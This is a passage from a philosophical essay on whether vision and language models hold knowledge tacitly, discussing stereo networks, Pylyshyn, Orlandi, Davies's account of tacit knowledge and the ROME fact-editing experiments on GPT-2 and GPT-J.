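The rest of the proof works out how the pictures are oriented relative to one another. Each picture contains two of the three crossing lines and so gives the angle between them. The three angles fix the lines' relative directions in space, much as three lengths fix a triangle, except that the mirror-image arrangement has the same angles. These directions give the orientations of the pictures, which in turn determine the depths.

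The object's rigidity is only implicit in the form of these equations, because each point has one depth for the whole sequence instead of a new depth in every view. An engineer could build a device to solve them without including a component that represents rigidity, and would then have no such component to edit if objects became soft.

The theorem does not show whether brains contain anything like this device. Real eyes do not receive parallel rays, but Longuet-Higgins extended the result to ordinary perspective. His method tolerates small errors unless the points are nearly in a plane or the images are nearly alike. A bigger difficulty is that people see depth in displays with fewer points or views than the theorem requires, and see it poorly when a rigid object moves in jerks. Human vision therefore cannot rely on rigidity alone. Pylyshyn agrees that other constraints must explain why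 people correctly see things that bend as they move, such as a walking person.

### Depth from two eyes

The second case, stereo vision, comes with an actual network. Because the eyes are a few centimetres apart, near and far objects line up slightly differently in the two retinal images. This difference in position, called *disparity*, indicates depth. To measure a spot's disparity, the visual system has to find the same spot in both images. Béla Julesz showed how hard this can be with *random-dot stereograms*, pairs of pictures that each look like random dots but show shapes floating at different depths when viewed together through a stereoscope. The pictures contain no familiar objects to help with the matching, and any dot in one could match many dots in the other. If each eye sees four dots in a row, there are 16 possible matches, of which 12 are false.

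Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, based two rules for matching on facts about the world. Each dot should have at most one disparity, because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter also holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth, so disparity should vary gradually almost everywhere. Neither rule is strictly true of images. A single spot in an image can receive light from both a goldfish and its bowl, and depth jumps wherever one object ends in front of another.

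The network has one unit for every possible match between a dot in the left image and a dot in the right. Two units that lie on the same line of sight from either eye *inhibit* each other, which means that when one is on, it tends to turn the other off. Units that stand for nearby places at the same disparity *excite* each other. All the units start on if both eyes have a dot in the right place, and then every unit updates at once, over and over, by the rule

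C(next) = σ(E − εI + C(start)).

C is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. E is the number of active units that excite the unit, I is the number that inhibit it, and ε sets the strength of inhibition. C(start) is the unit's initial value, through which the original images continue to influence it. In the simplest version, σ turns the unit on if the total reaches a threshold and off otherwise.

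Three evenly spaced dots on a wall show how it works. Each eye sees dots 1, 2 and 3, which allows nine matches. All nine units start switched on. Let ε be a half, let the threshold be 1, and let each unit receive excitation from every other unit with the same disparity. The unit that matches left dot 1 with right dot 1 gets 1 each from the units that match 2 with 2 and 3 with 3. The four active units that share a line of sight with it each subtract a half, for 2 in all, and its own starting value adds 1. Its total is therefore 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The other totals are as follows.

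| | Right dot 1 | Right dot 2 | Right dot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left dot 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Left dot 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left dot 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the three units on the diagonal stay on. In the next round each totals 3, since nothing inhibits it any more. Every other unit gets 1 from its starting value and loses 1 to the two active units on its lines of sight, so it stays off. The network has settled on a flat wall, with one match for each dot.

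The inhibitory links enforce a single match for each dot, and the excitatory links favour the set of matches that makes a smooth surface. Without inhibition, the first totals would be 3, 2 and 1, all nine units would stay on, and each dot would keep three matches. If the excitatory links were removed instead, all nine units would keep turning off and on together. This wiring can also lead the network to a wrong answer. Three dots at quite different depths could send the same two images to the eyes, and the network would still settle on a wall.

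The full version had seven layers of units, one for each disparity, with ε set to 2, a threshold of 3, and excitatory neighbourhoods five units wide. Given a stereogram in which half the squares were filled, it went from disorder to the correct stack of surfaces in 14 rounds. It also distinguished a circle from an octagon. In one stereogram, the dots of a central square matched perfectly at its border but less and less towards the middle. Marr and Poggio report that the middle seems to shimmer when people look at it, and the network's units there never settled.

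Each unit in the network stands for something like "a dot here, at this depth". No unit stands for either principle; the principles are present only in how the units are linked. Marr and Poggio write that the overall order stays "implicit in the network's structure". They also say that they derived the network from "an explicit representation of the two rules", but that representation is a diagram on paper, which they used to decide where the links should go.

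Their network is a counterexample to the idea that only a system with access to assumptions about surfaces could solve the problem. It shows that underdetermination does not imply stored knowledge, even if people see depth in some other way. They did not claim to have found this network in the brain. It would need many layers of cells, each sharply tuned to its own disparity, and they thought the evidence for such cells was indecisive.

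### Doing what it is wired to do

Pylyshyn builds a general theory from these cases. He says that on Helmholtz's account, the visual system would hypothesise that the moving dots belong to a rigid object and then check this against the images. On his own account, early vision "simply does what it is wired to do" and produces the rigid interpretation because, given the input and its own structure, it cannot compute any other. Theorists discover the constraint by asking why the results are usually right, but the visual system conforms to it without referring to it. People see the dots move in depth even on a screen they know to be flat, which fits this account well.

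Pylyshyn attributes the agreement between the wiring and the world to evolution. Most moving features that matter to people lie on rigid objects, so a system that produced rigid interpretations was generally right and useful. He remarks that a jellyfish might live in a different sort of world. The constraints can't guarantee the correct answer, but they only need to give it under common conditions.

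Theorists can also state the same constraint in more than one way. They can say that surfaces are smooth, which is a claim about the world, or that the computation selects the least irregular solution that fits the data, which is a mathematical principle that doesn't refer to surfaces. Pylyshyn treats both as descriptions of a system that follows its own intrinsic principles. This somewhat supports the idea that the constraint belongs to the theorist. If the visual system held an assumption the way a person holds a belief, there ought to be a fact about which of the two statements it held, but there is no obvious fact of this kind in the stereo network.

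Pylyshyn accepts that early vision carries out complex computations and that the interpretation of a whole display can affect the interpretation of a part. In the stereo network, for example, the match for one dot depends on the matches for its neighbours. He does not claim that early vision is simple or that information travels only one way through it, though his view is easily confused with those claims.

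Pylyshyn reinterprets Rock's work in this way. In the experiments with a sliding rectangle, the dots stopped moving when the rectangle looked solid. Seeing a rectangle as solid is itself a visual result, so Pylyshyn thinks that one part of early vision affected another. He also regards Rock's proposed rules for lightness as natural constraints, such as the rules that nearby regions in the same plane tend to receive equal light and that adjacent planes at an angle to each other do not. Computer vision already had at least fragments of a theory of lightness and colour based on such principles.

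He discusses another display by Rock and a colleague, in which a stereoscope adds a textured surface to Kanizsa's imaginary shape. When the shape should lie in front of the texture, people do not see it, because an opaque shape there would hide the visible texture. When the texture lies in front, people see the shape again, through what looks like a transparent textured sheet. A network could produce this apparent reasoning about what can hide what if units for a visible texture at one depth inhibited units for an opaque surface in front of it, much as rival matches inhibit each other in the stereo network.

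However, Pylyshyn only sketches this explanation. He does not describe a circuit for the sliding rectangle, with its corner pieces and misleading stripes, in the detail that Marr and Poggio gave for stereo vision. For Rock's harder displays, he extrapolates from problems that people had solved to problems that they had not. That was reasonable in 1999 because the principles are so alike, but Rock could fairly have answered that nobody had yet built the rival mechanism.

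### Solid objects that pass through each other

Pylyshyn argues more directly against the use of general knowledge, based on which regularities vision respects. In successful theories of vision, these regularities almost all concern light and geometry: near surfaces hide far ones, surfaces reflect light in certain ways, and objects keep their shape. The fact that one solid object cannot pass through another is just as familiar, yet the visual system readily produces percepts in which this happens.

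The *Ames window* is a flat trapezoid made to look like a rectangular window seen at an angle. When it turns steadily in a full circle, people see it swing back and forth. If the experimenter fixes a rigid rod through it at right angles, the two turn together, but people still see the window swing while the rod goes all the way round. They see the rod cut through the frame, as it would have to if both motions were real.

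Something similar happens when an observer with a dark filter over one eye watches two pendulums made of sand-filled detergent bottles on metal rods. The pendulums swing in opposite directions, one slightly behind the other. Signals from the darkened eye take longer to process, so that eye's image of a moving bottle lags behind the other eye's, and the visual system treats the lag as disparity. This *Pulfrich effect* makes each bottle seem to travel in an ellipse, one following the other around. The rods then appear to pass through each other, and from some angles the bottles do too, although they look solid.

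If the visual system chose interpretations by how well they fit everything the observer knows, it should reject these interpretations. Circuits for geometry and optics would have no basis for rejecting them. Pylyshyn adds that evolution might be expected to wire in principles of light and space, since they hold in practically every scene an animal meets.

The examples are strong evidence against Bruner, who hardly distinguished perception from thought, but much weaker evidence against Rock. Rock held that vision has its own separate reasoning system, which might have no premise about solidity or might give that premise less weight than the evidence of disparity.

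The inside of a hollow mask usually looks like an ordinary face that sticks out, even when the lighting would make a plain curved surface look hollow. Familiarity with faces, which is not a principle of optics, seems to override the assumption about light. Pylyshyn admits that this "could indeed be a case of cognitive over-ride", but notes that the brain probably has special machinery for the shapes of faces, perhaps innate. If so, the brain's wiring can have facts about one kind of object built into it, as well as facts about light, which somewhat weakens his point about the range of the constraints.

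### Orlandi's embedded view

For Pylyshyn, the states of early vision represent things and enter into computations, and only the principles that govern those computations are unrepresented. Orlandi (2011), in *Embedded seeing-as*, goes further and wants to remove most of the representations that come before the final percept. On this *embedded view*, the percept represents the world, but the states that lead up to it do not.

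Orlandi compares vision to an optical smoke alarm. Inside the alarm, a beam of light runs past a sensor without touching it. When smoke drifts in, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor, and the alarm sounds. The alarm works because smoke scatters light and usually comes from fire. Both facts help explain the alarm's behaviour, but nobody would say that the alarm knows them. Orlandi describes the alarm as relying on these facts without representing them, and thinks that vision relies on the rigidity of objects in the same way.

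The same argument applies to edges. A sudden change in brightness on the retina usually comes from an edge. Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed that the visual system detects these changes at several levels of blur and, when they line up, treats them as having one physical cause. Supporters of unconscious inference interpret this as reasoning: the system represents the changes, assumes that aligned changes have a common source, and concludes that there is an edge. Orlandi replies that the changes could simply cause the system to represent an edge, and that this works because edges do cause such changes.

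The view resembles that of the American psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that perception is direct. Gibson thought that the light around an observer, especially a moving one, already contains the relevant information, and that the visual system picks it up by something closer to resonance than to inference. Ullman's theorem partly supports this, since three views determine what one view leaves open, but only for a system that gives rigid interpretations. The information is therefore not in the light alone. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, reviewing Orlandi's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how Orlandi and Gibson differ. Both deny that representations come between the retina and the percept, but Orlandi insists that the percept itself represents the world and can be wrong. That makes illusions much easier to explain, because someone who looks at the Ames window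 can be said to represent it as swinging when it isn't.

Orlandi's main test case is an ambiguous figure that flips between two appearances. Supporters of inference say it flips because the visual system switches interpretations. Orlandi finds it curious that they use interpretation to explain both why most images look stable and why a few do not. A system that makes no inferences could also flip. If a network's links leave it with two equally stable patterns of activity, it may settle into either one, and fatigue or a small disturbance could push it into the other.

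The stereo network fits Pylyshyn's view better than Orlandi's, though. Orlandi counts a state as a representation if it carries information about something in the environment, can occur when that thing is absent, and serves in some cognitive task. A unit that is on for a false match in the network's first round seems to meet all three conditions, even though this activity comes well before the percept. The unit carries some information about whether there is a dot at a certain depth, it is on when no dot is there, and its activity helps determine the final answer. Orlandi could reply that the third condition requires more than helping to produce a percept, and that only the finished percept guides what the person does. That reply would save the view, but the dispute would then be about how large a role a state must play in a task to count as a representation.

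Bayesian models raise the same problem in another form. Their hypotheses, such as "bump, lit from above", appear to represent possible scenes before any percept exists. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Orlandi treats the priors in these models as biases wired into the visual system, and doubts that the visual system handles symbols for numbers like 0.9. Rescorla takes this to mean that the models are only useful metaphors. He concedes that it is unclear in what sense a brain could encode a prior, but complains that there is still little idea of how the embedded view would explain the many effects that Bayesian models cover. (His strongest argument is about how priors change with experience.)

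### Regularities that no single scene contains

The philosopher Christopher Mole and the psychologist Jiaying Zhao argued in *Vision and Abstraction* (2016) that experiments refute Orlandi's position. They accept Orlandi's account of what a representation is and try to show that, on that account, some of the states leading up to a percept must be representations. Their evidence concerns abstract regularities, patterns that exist only across many displays. In one experiment, Zhao and Ru Qi Yu asked people to estimate how many coloured circles were in an array. Participants gave lower estimates for arrays containing colours that had consistently appeared side by side during the experiment. They had apparently begun to count each pair as a single item, although they were not aware of the pairs.

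A smoke alarm relies on smoke that is actually in the chamber. But no single array contains the fact that red usually goes with green, so something in the observer has to carry that fact over from earlier arrays. Whatever does so carries information about a pattern in the environment, would mislead the observer if the pattern stopped, and affects how many circles there seem to be. By Orlandi's own standard, it looks like a representation. Mole and Zhao also argue that effects like this are not just effects on attention or memory, which Orlandi could have placed outside vision.

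Orlandi could best reply that experience has changed the wiring. In a network with units for red circles and units for green ones, each appearance of the pair could strengthen an excitatory link between the units. The two circles would then come to form a group, and the estimate would drop. The link would be a lasting effect of the earlier arrays, but the network would never look it up, just as the stereo network never looks up its own links. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Orlandi does explain perceptual learning this way.

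To make this reply, Orlandi has to tighten the definition of a representation. A strengthened link carries information about the past and can mislead, so the definition must exclude lasting features of the wiring and include only states that the system produces and uses as it works. A smoke alarm provides an independent reason for this restriction. The position of its sensor also reflects how smoke scatters light, and would be useless if smoke behaved differently. Without the restriction, even the alarm would count as representing how smoke scatters light, although it was supposed to work without representing that fact.

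The reply is most convincing when a regularity affects only one task. Suppose instead that people who had learned the colour pairs also searched for them faster, remembered them better and expected one colour on seeing the other. A separate new link could explain each effect, but it would be odd for all the links to appear together and disappear together when the pairing stopped. A single internal state that all the tasks depended on would explain this pattern better, whether or not that state contained anything like a written rule.

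## The middle position: tacit knowledge

Some philosophers hold that if many judgements depend on a single mechanism, that mechanism counts as a special kind of knowledge, called tacit knowledge, even if it contains no written rule. They developed the idea in a dispute about grammar that raised the same problem as the dispute about vision. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, so it is hard to say what makes one set of rules the one they follow.

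### Two grammars for the same sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the grammar of their language unconsciously. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, questioned this with a story about Danish schoolboys. Boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned, Latin-based grammar, and boys at another learn it from a more modern one. The two sets of rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences. Both sets therefore *fit* what all the boys say, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each boy is *guided* only by the set he learned. For Quine, guidance is causal, and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

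What native speakers say also fits both grammars, but most speakers cannot state either one, so by this standard neither guides them. Chomsky thought that one of the two could still be the right one, because speakers knew it implicitly. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers whether the sentence is good English does not help, because it is grammatical under both, and asking them which division is the real one does not help until someone explains what "real" means here. Quine was willing to accept Chomsky's claim, but only if it made an observable difference to what speakers would do, such as which rewordings or inferences they would accept.

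Pylyshyn states one constraint in two ways, "surfaces are smooth" and "choose the least irregular solution", and the same question arises about both. Quine would say that the stereo network fits both statements without being guided by either, just as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies.

### One mechanism behind many answers

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies agreed that guidance is causal, but not that people must be able to state the rules that guide them. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. Two speakers understand all hundred, but one has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while the other has a mechanism for each of the twenty words and works out the sentences from those. An injury that destroys the word-by-word speaker's mechanism for one name will spoil all ten sentences containing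 it, whereas the sentence-by-sentence speaker could lose one and keep the other nine. Learning a new name also gives the word-by-word speaker ten new sentences at once, while the other speaker must learn each one separately. These are differences in observable behavior, which is what Quine had asked for.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to language models. A system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule if nothing in it states the rule, but one internal cause produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge, such as the vending machine's stored table, and mere conformity to a rule, which Quine called fitting. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to one about slit pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog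 with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule describes its answers better, but not what happens inside the network.

Davies set three conditions. *Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. *Causal systematicity* requires that when a family of inputs and outputs shares a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism leads from those inputs to those outputs. Davies calls this mechanism a *causal common factor*. *Syntactic structure* requires that the inputs in the family also share some physical property that sends them to that mechanism. (The word "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

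The coin sorter shows why the condition about meaning is necessary. One hole handles all coins of a certain value, which share a diameter, so filling in the hole changes what happens to every one of them. It would be strange to conclude from this that the sorter knows anything, and on Davies's account it does not, because a coin rolling down a track does not represent anything to the sorter.

Budding illustrates the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, a single mechanism handles all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and each of the other landmarks has its own mechanism. In the other, the network has memorised each sentence separately. Suppose an experimenter changes one internal component so that the network completes the sentence in the top row below with "Berlin".

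| Sentence | Before the change | After it, with a common factor | After it, with memorised sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré-Cœur is located in … | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The two versions give the same answers before the change, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. After the change, they disagree about two of the sentences. If the answer about the Sacré-Cœur had also changed, the experimenter would have found a mechanism for Paris in general rather than one for the Eiffel Tower.

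This answers part of Quine's question. Two grammars that divide a sentence differently predict different patterns of damage, so an experiment could favour one of them. But if two rules group the inputs the same way and differ only in wording, the same mechanism corresponds to both. Such an experiment could not show whether a visual system tacitly knows that surfaces are smooth or tacitly knows to choose the least irregular solution.

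To have tacit knowledge that light comes from above, a visual system needs a mechanism that affects other judgements involving light as well as those about shaded discs. A system that only compares the top of a disc with the bottom may have one mechanism for all shaded discs, but it would tacitly know only a rule about discs. The evidence on people is mixed. Adams and her colleagues found that training carried over from shape to lightness, as a common factor would predict, but Kobayashi and colleagues found different light directions for the two tasks, which suggests partly separate mechanisms.

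If someone built the stereo network out of wires, each inhibitory link would affect only a few matches, and no single component would make the network settle on one match per dot. The network would follow that rule without tacitly knowing it. In a computer simulation, though, one stored number, ε, sets the strength of all the inhibition, and changing it affects every match in the image. Davies's standard depends on what causes a system to follow a rule, so the simulation could have tacit knowledge that the wired network lacks, even though they carry out the same calculation.

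### Can networks meet the third condition?

Davies himself denied that neural networks with *distributed representations* could have tacit knowledge. In these networks, a word corresponds to a pattern of activation across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs about coffee may have no physical property in common. If they don't, different mechanisms may process them, and then the network has no common factor for coffee. A network that lacks syntactic structure therefore also lacks causal systematicity.

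Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical in every input. Language models begin by turning each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and training places words with similar meanings close together. If nearby inputs go through the same mechanism, their closeness is enough of a shared property. This seems right, since even a single unit can respond in the same way to many slightly different patterns. But closeness does not guarantee the same response, because two very similar inputs can fall on opposite sides of a unit's threshold. Only experiments can establish whether similar sentences really share a mechanism.

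Sentences that use the same name may come close to meeting the original condition. In the language model GPT-2, the numbers for a word at first depend only on the word and its position, and later layers add the context. All sentences containing "Eiffel Tower" therefore start with nearly the same numbers for those words. Budding's weaker condition matters more for sentences that refer to the tower in other ways.

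### The ROME experiments

Budding's main evidence comes from a study by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tried to find and change individual facts in two early language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. These models are *transformers*, which process a text as a series of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in a stack of layers. Each layer contains an *attention* module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* module, which works on each token separately.

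To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenters record all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the clean activations for one token at one layer. If this makes "Seattle" much more probable again, the restored activations carry information that matters for the answer.

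They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state of a single token at layer 15 raised it most, by 8.7 points, when that token was the last one in the subject's name. At that token, the feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name.

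They then changed facts with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. A feed-forward module ends by multiplying its activations, k, by a table of weights, W. They treated k as a key that identifies the subject and the result, Wk, as a value that contains what the model recalls about it. To make the key k\* for the Space Needle produce a new value v\*, they replaced W with

W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

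where C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. They chose v\* by searching for a value that would make the model give the new answer while continuing "Space Needle is a" much as before.

The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For a key k, the module's output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

For k\* itself this fraction is 1, so the module produces exactly v\*. Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that C makes no difference, and that k\* is (1, 0). A similar key, (0.9, 0.1), then gets 90 per cent of the change, while (0, 1) gets none. Such an edit therefore spreads to inputs with similar keys and can leave those with very different keys unchanged, so closeness can take the place of an identical property.

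To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. For each edit, they checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the true one, both for the original wording and for rewordings. They also checked whether the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect. The table gives the percentage of successes.

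| Model | New answer, original wording | New answer, rewordings | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary further training of GPT-J on the new statements did nearly as well on rewordings, at 96.6 per cent, but the true answer stayed more probable than the new one for only 10.3 per cent of similar subjects. ROME's edits were far more selective. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text in which he worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

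The measure of success is lenient, though, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, it was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the original wording but by only 62.7 for rewordings. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". If a common factor lies behind these answers, it corresponds to a rule that leads from the Space Needle to Seattle, not to the fact that the two belong together.

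Budding thinks the results largely match what a common factor would produce, because one edit changes a family of answers and leaves most others unchanged. That makes them preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. Budding admits that neither result is perfect and units in such networks often take part in several unrelated computations.

The problem with this argument is that an edit could change a model's answer for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower even if the model had learned the old answer separately for each one. The edit could insert the new answer at a point that all these sentences pass through. Similarly, a post office can redirect all of someone's letters to a new house because they pass through the same office, even though the old address came from each sender's own address book and not from the office.

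### Locating a fact and changing it

If causal tracing finds the mechanism that holds a fact, editing should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. Meng and colleagues reported that it did, but they compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

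At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

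Average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which arguably left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and several editing methods. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. They added the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway.

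Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what the model has gathered elsewhere. They still see some use in tracing, because it correctly indicated that ROME works better on the last token of a subject's name than on other tokens.

Two newer studies also suggest that good places to edit a fact are not necessarily where the model stores it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing each fact at every layer in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In most cases, using the single best layer for a whole collection of facts worked nearly as well as using each fact's own best layer. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the success rate was 98.7 per cent with the single layer and 100 per cent with each fact's own. The gap was wider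 for a set of biographical facts in Gemma3-12B, at 85.4 against 93.0 per cent, but the success rate at the layer picked by causal tracing was only 68.2 per cent. The best place to edit therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the fact.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, looked at individual examples in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing placed information about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. This is some evidence against the idea that one mechanism handles every wording. However, a mechanism could be spread over several layers, and a few examples cannot settle the question.

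Benz and colleagues also edited the model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then decoded its activations at each layer into the words those activations most favoured. Before the edit, a word connected with South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. They take this as a sign that the model processed the new answer differently from the old one. If so, the edit was more like diverting the model to a new answer than correcting the stored information behind the old one.

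Some evidence suggests that locating a fact in a model may help in editing it, if the method is precise enough. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process both speech and text, edits were better and more selective at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that methods that choose whole layers by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and that choosing individual units gives better results. Neither result shows that a successful edit has changed the mechanism that produced the original answer.

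Budding accepts that causal tracing may not find the right common factors and that a factor may extend over several layers. That is reasonable, but it makes the criterion easier to meet. If a common factor can include any number of layers, the whole network is a common factor for everything it does. The idea remains informative only if experimenters can change the supposed factor without disturbing unrelated answers. They should also be able to switch it off and show that the whole family of original answers disappears, because a change that produces a new answer may have only overridden the old ones.

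Budding's later thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets stricter criteria for such experiments, based on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. The theory requires that an experiment testing whether one thing causes another affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. ROME has trouble meeting this requirement because it chooses v\* for its power to produce the new answer. The thesis examines two methods of explaining models and finds that at least one of them probably identifies tacit knowledge, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

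### Is it knowledge?

The middle position turns a dispute about the word "knowledge" into a question that experiments can address. In both brains and trained networks, researchers can look for a mechanism that produces a family of related answers, and they don't first have to decide whether that mechanism contains anything like a sentence.

But Pylyshyn could accept the mechanism and still refuse to call it knowledge. Suppose one circuit in early vision produced every judgement that depends on the direction of light. The observer might then meet Davies's conditions for tacitly knowing that light comes from above. Pylyshyn could reply that the circuit is just a large embodied constraint, and that it does not become a premise in reasoning just because it has more effects than a circuit for discs.

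Budding acknowledges similar doubts and sets them aside. To know that Paris is the capital of France, a person needs some idea of what France is and what a capital is. But a speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it, and normally uses that knowledge only to produce and understand sentences. Beliefs have many more uses, and in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* Stich distinguishes them by our conscious access to them and by how freely they combine with other beliefs in inference. Even in language models, edits to a stored fact often fail to carry over to what follows from the new fact.

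A common factor would not satisfy Rock either, because it could be a simple bottleneck in the wiring rather than the kind of represented rule he had in mind. Finding a common factor would show that a principle has a single cause inside the visual system, but not whether ordinary reasoning, or anything else outside vision, can use that principle.

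## First test: is the principle available outside the process that uses it?

Pylyshyn says that a constraint built into early vision "is not available to any processes outside of the visual system". Even if some people call it implicit knowledge that never reaches consciousness, he replies, nobody can in general use it to draw conclusions about the world. Ordinary knowledge doesn't have this limit, so someone who knows that most objects are rigid can use that fact to load a car as well as to make sense of moving dots.

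Early vision passes its results, such as the shapes of surfaces, to the rest of the mind, but not the principle it uses to produce them. People constantly reason from those results.

Pylyshyn appeals to common experience here to support two claims. Observers cannot state the principles that let them see shape in shading, and they cannot use those principles for anything else. Either ability can exist without the other. A dog that remembers where its owner keeps the food can use this knowledge in several ways but cannot tell anyone, while a schoolchild may recite a formula without being able to apply it.

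A right answer is also not enough to pass the test. Most people know that light usually comes from above, and could use this to work out which way up to hang a photograph of sand dunes. But they could have learned it by being outdoors, so their answer doesn't show that anything outside vision has access to whatever makes a shaded disc look like a bump. The transfer that Adams and her colleagues found, from judging shape to judging lightness, doesn't pass either, because both judgements belong to vision.

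### States that help to cause beliefs

In 1978 Stich used the same two features to separate beliefs from *subdoxastic states*, psychological states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs. In one of his examples, a viewer looking at one of Julesz's random-dot stereograms sees some of the dots floating in front of the others and believes that they are in front, but cannot say why. Something in the viewer must have measured the disparity between the two images.

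Suppose a state in the viewer represents a dot as slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot is on the right retina. A vision scientist could believe the same thing after reading it off an instrument or hearing it from a colleague. Combined with suitable other beliefs, that belief could lead the scientist to almost any conclusion, which is why Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". But the viewer's state leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other aspects of the scene, and probably no belief can produce it.

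The same contrast appears in grammar. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a certain rule, and she comes to believe that if English has this rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who explicitly believed in the rule would draw that conclusion at once, whether or not the rule was correct.

Stich also discusses a case that nearly separates the two features. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, identical except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not identify any difference between the two. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, so they may have been able to report the information. But Stich thinks the question would have caused a new belief rather than bringing to mind one they already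 held, as a question about their mother's maiden name would.

Stich's reason is that the information about the pupils did not combine with anything else. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger would not have concluded that several features had changed. So Stich relies on the information's isolation from other inferences where the evidence about reporting is unclear. If he is right about the question, a person can also work out a correct report afresh, without reading it off the state that had the original effect.

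Stich does not know why the two features usually go together, though he suspects a shared mechanism. More important for the dispute about vision, he describes subdoxastic states as storing information and thinks inferences probably connect them. He says that whether the processing behind perception counts as inference depends on how closely it resembles ordinary reasoning, which is a matter for research.

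Harman, whose account of inference Kiefer uses, had also accepted inference in perception. But he assumed that only beliefs can be premises, so he treated even the stimulation of the retina as a belief. Stich rejects that assumption. On his view, a state can fail both halves of Pylyshyn's test and still be a premise.

### Premises that nothing else can reach

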